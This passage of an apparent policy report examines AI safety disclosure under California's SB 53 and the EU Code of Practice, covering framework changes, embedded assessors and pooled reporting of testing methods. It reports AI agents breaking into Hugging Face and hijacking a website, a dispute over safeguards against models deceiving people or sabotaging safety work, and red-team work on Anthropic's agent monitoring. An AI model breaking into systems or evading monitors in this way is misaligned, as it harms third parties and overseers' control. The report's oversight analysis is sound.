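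The rise from 60% to 67% could easily be chance, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The figures therefore give no sign of a general improvement, though they don't show that the law made explanations worse. The share of weakenings was slightly lower afterwards, so there is also little support for the fear that binding frameworks would lead to many weaker promises.

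Zhu used AI models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The hardest distinction to make consistently was between vague and adequate explanations. But other AI models reached similar overall rates on a sample, and the texts and codes are public.

The study also explains how a developer can comply with SB 53 and still leave readers uninformed. The law requires developers to explain why a framework changed, but a paragraph on the company's general approach can meet that requirement. Zhu proposes that developers also list each important change and its direction. A marked-up copy shows most of this automatically. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven framework revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework that closely follows SB 53's wording and includes a list of changes. It has withdrawn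 the three earlier versions of that document, so readers can't check the list against them.

xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions studied. The latest, from December 2025 to June 2026, contained 44 important changes. If xAI relies on that document to satisfy SB 53, the missing justification could be a breach, although the study doesn't accuse the company of one.

There seems to be no similar study of system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI published long cards promptly in late 2026, but both had often done so before the law. Better evidence would come from companies that published cards late, or not at all, for important models in 2025, and a fair count would have to include every new model those companies released in 2025 and 2026.

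### An alleged breach by OpenAI

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) appeared on 5 February with a new coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

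According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the new model's card. OpenAI had found no such autonomy, but said it had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones.

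The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy in this way, because an earlier and weaker model already led public rankings for completing long tasks. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the unclear rule before relying on it to release a model. That criticism is fair whichever reading is correct, because a framework does little to restrain a developer that can decide what a rule means when the rule becomes inconvenient.

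The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding on the complaint seems to have followed, so the breach remains an allegation. That same month, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

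The dispute shows one clear benefit of compulsory disclosure. Outsiders could compare a binding promise with a published card and take a precise accusation to an official who can sue. Under the voluntary commitments of 2023, they could have complained only to the company and the press. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also pointed out how little SB 53 demands. A company chooses its own plan, may change it, and mainly has to follow it and be honest about it.

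### The incident that the law missed

A more serious test came in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that state officials discussed the case at a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in.

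Bauer-Kahan's remark shows that even a senior lawmaker couldn't tell whether companies were breaking the law. The public can't check the confidential incident reports, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the versions legislators and the governor receive may omit what companies call trade secrets.

The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is good evidence for voluntary disclosure, since the companies revealed embarrassing failures that they could legally have kept secret. But disclosure was incomplete. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

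The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and co-authors also recommends that California make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government and strengthen the network of people able to test developers' claims. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one writer now at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

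### Why an unchecked report may prove little

SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether a report is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded. That could matter for disclosure if contractors helped run or grade a developer's tests.

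A simple calculation shows why checking matters. Suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous flaw. Developers publish reassuring reports on 95% of the sound models. They also publish them on 80% of the flawed ones, because their tests miss the flaw or their summaries leave it out. Among models with a reassuring report, the share with a flaw is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

The reassuring report lowers the reader's estimated chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17%. If independent assessors found most of these flaws, so that only 20% of flawed models got a reassuring report, the estimate would fall to 5%. A law that increased the number of reports without changing how often they missed a flaw would give readers hardly any more reason for confidence.

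This can happen without developers lying, because a team may stop investigating once it gets the answer it hoped for. Bommasani and colleagues based their case for independent checks partly on the history of consumer products and energy.

### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outside testers access to their offices and internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two trials. In March, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

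The second trial shows how a company can shape a report without editing it. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. Mission Local reports that they examined only the 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or its response, so their report could only describe what the agents did.

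Larger arrangements followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms with what Charnock and colleagues had recommended.

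| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR, less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Equal to that of staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Who publishes | METR, without a company veto | The assessors, independently | The assessors, in detail and at least every three months |
| What the company can remove or delay | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays | It can make narrowly defined redactions, and the assessors state whether these affect their conclusions |

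Both companies have given up the power to block a report outright, which makes these assessments more credible than a sentence in a system card saying that outsiders tested the model. But the companies can still redact reports, and "confidential" could cover almost anything inside an AI company, including the fact that a safeguard failed. The recommended statement about redactions would take little effort, and readers would at least know when the missing text mattered.

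A request to delay publication can matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor finds a serious weakness the week before a release and publishes two months later, customers will have used the model for most of that time without knowing about the weakness. A short delay is reasonable while the company fixes a weakness that attackers could exploit, but the agreement should limit how long the delay can last.

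Embedding assessors also carries risks. They may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising and vetting them, and requiring waiting periods before they can join a competitor. Assessors might also grow too close to the staff they work with, or avoid harsh conclusions to be invited back.

The arrangements are voluntary, so a company could narrow them or let them lapse. In December 2026 California lawmakers proposed making something similar compulsory, with independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). If lawmakers pursue this, they will have to decide who chooses the auditors and who settles disputes over redactions. A state official who could read the disputed passage in confidence would be better placed to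 settle such a dispute than the company or the auditor.

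## What could pooled disclosure of testing methods add?

A regulator that receives confidential reports from several developers can publish their combined findings, usually without naming any company. This is called aggregated disclosure. A neutral body such as a research institute could do the same if developers agreed to supply the information. Either might publish a count, such as how many developers compare their models with human experts, or a range, such as the fewest and most attempts any developer allowed. Either might also warn that several developers rely on the same faulty test.

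No regulator seems to have published such a report about frontier models. The EU's AI Office could probably publish one soonest, because signatories of the Code of Practice already send it most of the information it would need.

### What the AI Office already receives

Signatories normally give the office a Model Report by the time they put a model with systemic risk on the market. Measure 7.3 of the Code, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires them to include all evaluation results that help to explain the model's risks, along with:

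- how they ran each evaluation, and the tests and tasks in it;
- how they scored it;
- how they elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these apply, and across model versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks;
- what access and resources their own testers and any outside evaluators had.

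Measure 7.2 adds a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail. System cards seldom include those conditions. Signatories may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it, and they generally update it every six months for their most capable models. The office could therefore follow how testing practices change without requesting new information.

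The collection has gaps. Small companies may give less detail, and developers that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, must give the office documentation under the AI Act but don't have to submit a Model Report in this form.

Pooled information would also help the signatories themselves. They promise to elicit their models' abilities with at least state-of-the-art techniques, and the Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of such models accept as the best methods. But a developer can't read its rivals' Model Reports, so it has to guess what they accept. If the office described the range of current methods, a developer with weak ones would have trouble claiming that it didn't know about better ones. But some developers might aim only for the middle of the published range, so the office should describe the best methods as well as the typical ones.

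### What the confidentiality rules allow

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and public security. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, doesn't mention statistics. The most natural reading is that the office may publish a figure if nobody can use it to work out a company's secret.

The same article limits how the office could produce the figure. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. So the office probably couldn't send developers a long questionnaire just to compile statistics. It would have to take its counts from the Model Reports and, to show a trend, keep the counts after deleting the reports. The office has a reason to do this work, because Article 56 requires the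 Commission to evaluate regularly whether codes of practice are achieving their objectives.

Article 78 also preserves the authorities' rights and duties to issue warnings. If the office found that several developers were using a test with a faulty answer key, it would have a good argument for saying so publicly.

The European Commission already has a procedure for disputes over what is secret. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers formal proceedings that may end in a fine, and has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version without the secrets. If the Commission thinks it may disclose the material anyway, because the material isn't secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosure, the company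 has a week to object. The Commission then decides and gives its reasons.

These rules don't cover routine Model Reports, but the AI Office could follow the same steps. It could show each developer the relevant part of a draft and ask for specific objections. A company that objected would have to explain why a statement such as "seven of eight developers use human experts" revealed a trade secret.

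### What eight reports show that one does not

Pooling could reveal risks that few developers test for. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the usual subjects of members' tests. Some developers also test for deception and attempts to undermine control. Mass manipulation isn't on the list. The final Code came out three months later, so practice may have changed, and counting the developers that test for manipulation would show whether it has.

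The same report is useful for seeing how much methods differ, because it describes three quite different ways to reach the conclusion that a model is safe enough:

- In a relative assessment, the developer shows that the new model is no more capable than one it already considers acceptable.
- In a bottleneck assessment, it tests for a particular skill that experts think an attacker would lack, such as practical laboratory work.
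- In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the developer compares their success.

A threat simulation gives the most direct evidence but takes far longer. A relative assessment is quick but only as good as the evidence about the older model. Suppose six of eight developers relied on relative assessments and had last run a threat simulation two years earlier. Each card might look reasonable by itself, but the industry would be relying on old evidence. The office could also count how many testing teams got the 20 working days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

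Pooling would also make it easier to find a fault in a test that many developers use. Say that the grading software wrongly marks 10% of answers. A regulator with five random samples from one developer would see at least one wrong mark with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If eight developers used the same software and each sent five samples, the probability would be

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The calculation assumes that errors fall at random, and the regulator would still have to notice the wrong mark. But if it had only one developer's samples, they would more often than not contain no wrong mark.

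Tests also become less useful as AI models improve. In their model of how benchmarks lose value, Esposito and Zhang assume that a question separates AI models best when its difficulty is close to what the leading models can manage. If all eight developers' models answer the same 80 questions correctly on a 100-question test, only the other 20 can distinguish them. A developer whose model scores 90% can't see this from its own results, but someone with question-by-question results from all eight can. Esposito and Zhang also argue that companies invest too little in new tests, because whoever writes a good one captures only part of its value to society. Public funders could use a pooled report to see which tests most need replacing.

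To show how testing practice changes over time, a regulator has to account for changes in which developers report. If six of eight developers test for a risk one year and six of ten do so the next, the share falls from 75% to 60% even though no developer stopped testing. Comparing only the developers that reported in both years avoids this error.

The most valuable figure might be the gap between the Model Reports and the public cards. Suppose seven developers told the AI Office how many attempts lay behind each hacking score, but only two published the number. Requiring publication would then add very little work, because the companies already had the number. If only two had recorded it, lawmakers would need to improve the testing before addressing disclosure. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because they see only the cards.

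METR planned something similar without a legal mandate. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed assessing each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems and combining the results into regular public assessments of the whole industry. METR has since listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. An outside body can evidently get leading developers to take part, although any of them could later withdraw.

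### Why it cannot replace named reports

No one can use pooled information to hold a particular developer to account. An industry average can't help a hospital choose between two models or California's attorney general decide which developer to sue. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because both the framework and the system card carried OpenAI's name. Pooling also benefits a careless company, because an average that includes more careful rivals hides its poor methods.

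Pooling doesn't make the information accurate either. If all eight developers overestimate how well they elicited their models' abilities, the average of their estimates will also be too high. The regulator can reduce this problem by reading the samples and questioning companies.

Removing company names can protect a trade secret, because competitors no longer know whose it is. But some details are unsafe to publish even without names. An attacker can use a prompt that gets past a safeguard just as well without knowing which company found it.

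### The eighth developer

With so few companies, readers can identify one even from a report that names none, which statisticians call re-identification. Suppose the AI Office has Model Reports from eight developers and announces that seven of them compare their biological test results with those of human experts. If seven of the eight companies' public cards include such a comparison, readers know that the eighth company doesn't make one, although neither the company nor the office has said so.

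A less complete public record still narrows down which company is the exception. If only five cards mention human experts, the exception is one of the remaining three companies, and a reader with no other information would give each a one-in-three chance of being it, up from one in eight. Two of those three do make the comparison privately and may now be wrongly suspected. They can clear themselves by disclosing it, but once both do, everyone can identify the exception.

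Readers can already use public information to identify companies in pooled disclosures. The Frontier Model Forum has published a table of biological tests from 2023 and 2024 by organisation and method. It lists benchmark tests by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but only controlled studies with human participants for Meta. If a regulator had announced that three of these four companies ran biological benchmarks, readers could easily have concluded that Meta was the one that didn't. They might have been wrong, because the forum warns that the list is incomplete.

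Competitors can learn more than the public from pooled figures, since each knows its own. If the office reported that two developers used an average of 30 attempts, the one that used 10 would know that the other used 50. Successive reports can also reveal what a single company does. One year's report might say that seven of eight developers make a comparison. If a ninth developer joins and the next report says seven of nine, the newcomer is probably one of the two that don't.

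If readers can guess which developer a fact describes, the harm depends on the fact. The absence of human experts is embarrassing but hardly a valuable secret, and the public might be better off knowing about it. But an unusual elicitation technique could be worth a lot to a competitor. The office should decide in advance which kinds of fact deserve protection, so that it doesn't hide ordinary shortcomings just to keep readers from guessing whose they are.

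### Remedies from official statistics

National statistical offices deal with this problem whenever one or two companies dominate an industry. Their usual remedies work much better with thousands of companies than with the 5 to 15 that the Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover.

Many statistical offices withhold a figure if it describes fewer than three contributors. If the AI Office applied this rule to both sides of a count, it could publish how many developers follow a practice only when at least three do and at least three don't. With eight developers, it could publish only counts of three, four or five. With 15, it could publish any count from three to 12, but with five it could publish nothing. The rule would also suppress many of the findings that matter most, such as that all but one company runs a particular test.

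| Remedy | What the office might publish about the eight developers | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Nothing, because only one developer lacks the comparison | The finding |
| Range | "Between five and eight developers" | Whether practice improved from five to eight |
| Delay | "Seven of eight", two years later | The chance to act while people still use the models |
| Random error added to the count | "About six" | Any finding that depends on one or two companies |
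| Counting tests instead of developers | "66 of 120 tests" | The fact that one developer made no comparisons at all |

The range works fairly well here, because a reader who finds seven matching cards can't tell whether the true number is seven or eight. Delay makes identifying the eighth company less damaging but doesn't prevent it, and two years is a very long time when developers release important new models every few months. Adding random error doesn't suit a group of eight, because each company is 12.5% of the total and an error large enough to hide one would make the count too inaccurate to be useful. It works well for a group of 8,000, where a small error is enough to hide one company.

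Counting tests gives the office larger numbers, but a company that runs half of the 120 tests would strongly affect the result. Statistical offices often withhold figures in which one contributor has too large a share, or ask that contributor for permission. The AI Office could also ask, since it would need to contact only a few companies. But if seven companies agreed and the eighth refused, the eighth would again be identifiable.

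A bigger pool would help. In their statement on the final text, the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones. Raising the threshold would focus supervision on the models that are probably most dangerous, but it would also keep the pool small. Sharing reports between governments wouldn't add many companies, because California, New York and the EU largely supervise the same ones. Narayan suggests that American states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel, and Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. Both could help officials compare what a developer told each of them.

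### California's first incident report

California will soon publish pooled information about frontier AI safety incidents, but not about testing methods. SB 53, as reproduced in Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to report every year, in anonymised and aggregated form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of official reports, lists the first report as due to the legislature by 1 January 2027, so there is no report to assess yet.

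CalMatters points out that the report won't show which models pose a threat. But anonymity may do little to hide the companies involved in well-known incidents. If the office described a group of AI agents that broke into a company hosting AI models, most informed readers would think of OpenAI and Hugging Face. That break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which suggests that the first report may contain very few incidents. With only two or three cases, the office couldn't describe them in enough detail to be useful without identifying the companies.

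Every developer runs tests, so testing reports would give the AI Office material from all of them each year, whether or not anything went wrong.

### What aviation's confidential reports achieved

Aviation has the best-known system of confidential safety reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

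The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral collector of reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA accounts of dangerous situations. Its analysts remove identifying details, issue alerts and put the accounts in a public database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

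The system has collected more than two million reports, and its alerts have led to corrections to charts, airport markings and procedures. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports about one problem may mean only that more people chose to report it.

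Two features would transfer well to AI testing. A neutral collector might get franker accounts than a regulator that can impose fines, and a description of what went wrong is often more useful than a statistic. If one developer found that its model could read the answers to a hacking test, the others would benefit from hearing about it quickly, as TWA's pilots would have from United's warning.

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but a company would be easy to identify among only eight. ASIAS, a later American programme, is a closer comparison. Since 2007 it has pooled safety data from airlines, and a participating airline can compare itself privately with the combined figures. The AI Office could similarly tell the eighth developer, in confidence, that it was the only one not using human experts. The company would feel some pressure to improve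 even if the office published only a range.

### The OECD's named reports and pooled summary

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, an AI initiative that the G7 began in 2023. Each organisation answers a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers under the organisation's name, along with an analysis of all the responses. Participants in the first round included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD (2025).

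The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* draws on 20 reports from named organisations, so re-identification isn't a problem. Readers can also check the analysis against the reports. Its findings on testing are very general. Many organisations say they use adversarial testing, and developers of highly capable models have set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The summary doesn't count how many do each or describe differences in attempts, elicitation or human baselines. Its most informative finding on disclosure is that companies with consumer products tend to publish model or system cards, while those that sell to businesses mainly disclose information through contracts.

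The reports weren't always comparable, partly because the framework covered everyone from frontier developers to small teams building regional language models. Some participants did find the exercise useful internally, because preparing an answer made technical, legal and executive staff talk to each other and let them compare their company with others.

Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. This is a reasonable concern in a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits a weakness can rank below one that never looked for it. But companies with weak practices would also benefit from having no ranking, and a compulsory scheme wouldn't depend on companies' willingness to join.

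The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is moving further from frontier testing. Its first round now includes 25 reports. Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, is simpler and focuses particularly on small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). The OECD planned another analysis of reports received by 1 September. More participants will make the pooled findings more representative of companies that use AI, but probably less informative about the few that build the most capable models.

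### What developers publish together

The Frontier Model Forum's reports come closest to pooled disclosure of testing methods. They are more detailed than the OECD's summary because people who run the tests contribute to them. The Forum's account of capability assessments gives practical advice, such as how to distinguish a model's refusal to answer from a lack of ability. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on the level of biological ability that should lead a developer to test further or add safeguards.

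The forum presents its account of capability assessments as a view of the whole field, not a description of any one organisation's methods. Readers learn what the members consider good practice, but not how many members follow it or how often a method has failed. The members also decide what to include, and no outsider checks the account against their internal records.

An attempt to agree on rules for disclosure shows how this can weaken a report. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), in March 2025 the forum proposed three tiers for information about biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets them out:

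- The public would receive general methods, the models tested, an example task, the main results and the study's limitations.
- Trusted experts, governments and other developers would also receive detailed methods and full threat models.
- Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets would stay with the few parties that need them, though a developer might share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period such as 12 months.

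The forum placed elicitation, the attempt to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, in the middle tier. It acknowledged that many experts wanted developers to publish their techniques, but it found too little consensus to recommend this. It suggested that developers might still publish the hours they spent or their general approach, such as giving the model tools. A regulator could publish the range of hours across all companies without their agreement. That would at least show whether some developers spend ten times as long on elicitation as others.

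Some experts the forum consulted also thought developers should disclose more about their tests when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because readers need to know how hard the developer looked, and a method that failed to find the ability is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeded.

Members share more among themselves under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, including information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and that the forum has used the agreement to develop documents on good practice and related test data. The forum says the exchanges have supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it gives no figures.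 It planned to invite other frontier developers, which would matter for a small company that lacks the resources to find every weakness itself.

### A common template would tell readers more

A regulator could instead require every developer to publish the same facts in the same format under its own name. It could draw on the STREAM standard and ask for the model version, number of attempts, tools, human baseline and grading method. Readers could then calculate the pooled figures themselves, but they could not reliably work out every company's answers from pooled figures alone.

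Outsiders can already do some of this with ordinary cards, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* did for three companies. That meant searching each report for the answers, which a template would have made much quicker. If the template had required an answer to every question, there would also have been no need to guess whether a missing fact meant that the developer hadn't measured something or had left it out.

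The AI Office can't simply impose such a template through the present Code, because Measure 10.2 requires publication only where it is necessary, but it could probably publish a pooled report under the existing rules. A pooled report can also draw on details that would be too sensitive to publish for each company, such as how much effort a developer spent on each elicitation technique. Preparing the report could help the office design the template by showing it which facts developers already record and which terms they use differently.

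### Keeping the questions secret

If every developer runs its own private test, the scores are not comparable, even with a template or a pooled report. Developers could solve this by all using one public test, but publishing its questions would soon make the test unreliable.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggests publishing some of a test's questions and hiding the rest. Readers have to trust that the published questions are typical, since a developer could easily choose its best ones. A regulator or auditor with the full set could choose which questions to publish at random.

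Esposito and Zhang propose protected pools of questions under independent governance. A neutral body that held such a pool could give every model the same unseen questions, publish its procedure in full and report each model's scores by name. The public could then both compare models and hold their developers accountable, which pooled disclosure can't make possible.

A shared test would also concentrate the risks. One leak could spoil it for every developer, and if its questions missed an important danger, every developer's results would miss it too. Developers should therefore keep running their own tests. The body could limit the damage from leaks by replacing a quarter of the questions each year and publishing the old ones. Outsiders could check the retired questions for errors, and within four years they would have seen the whole original set. The new questions would have to differ enough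 from the published ones that a model couldn't answer them from memory.
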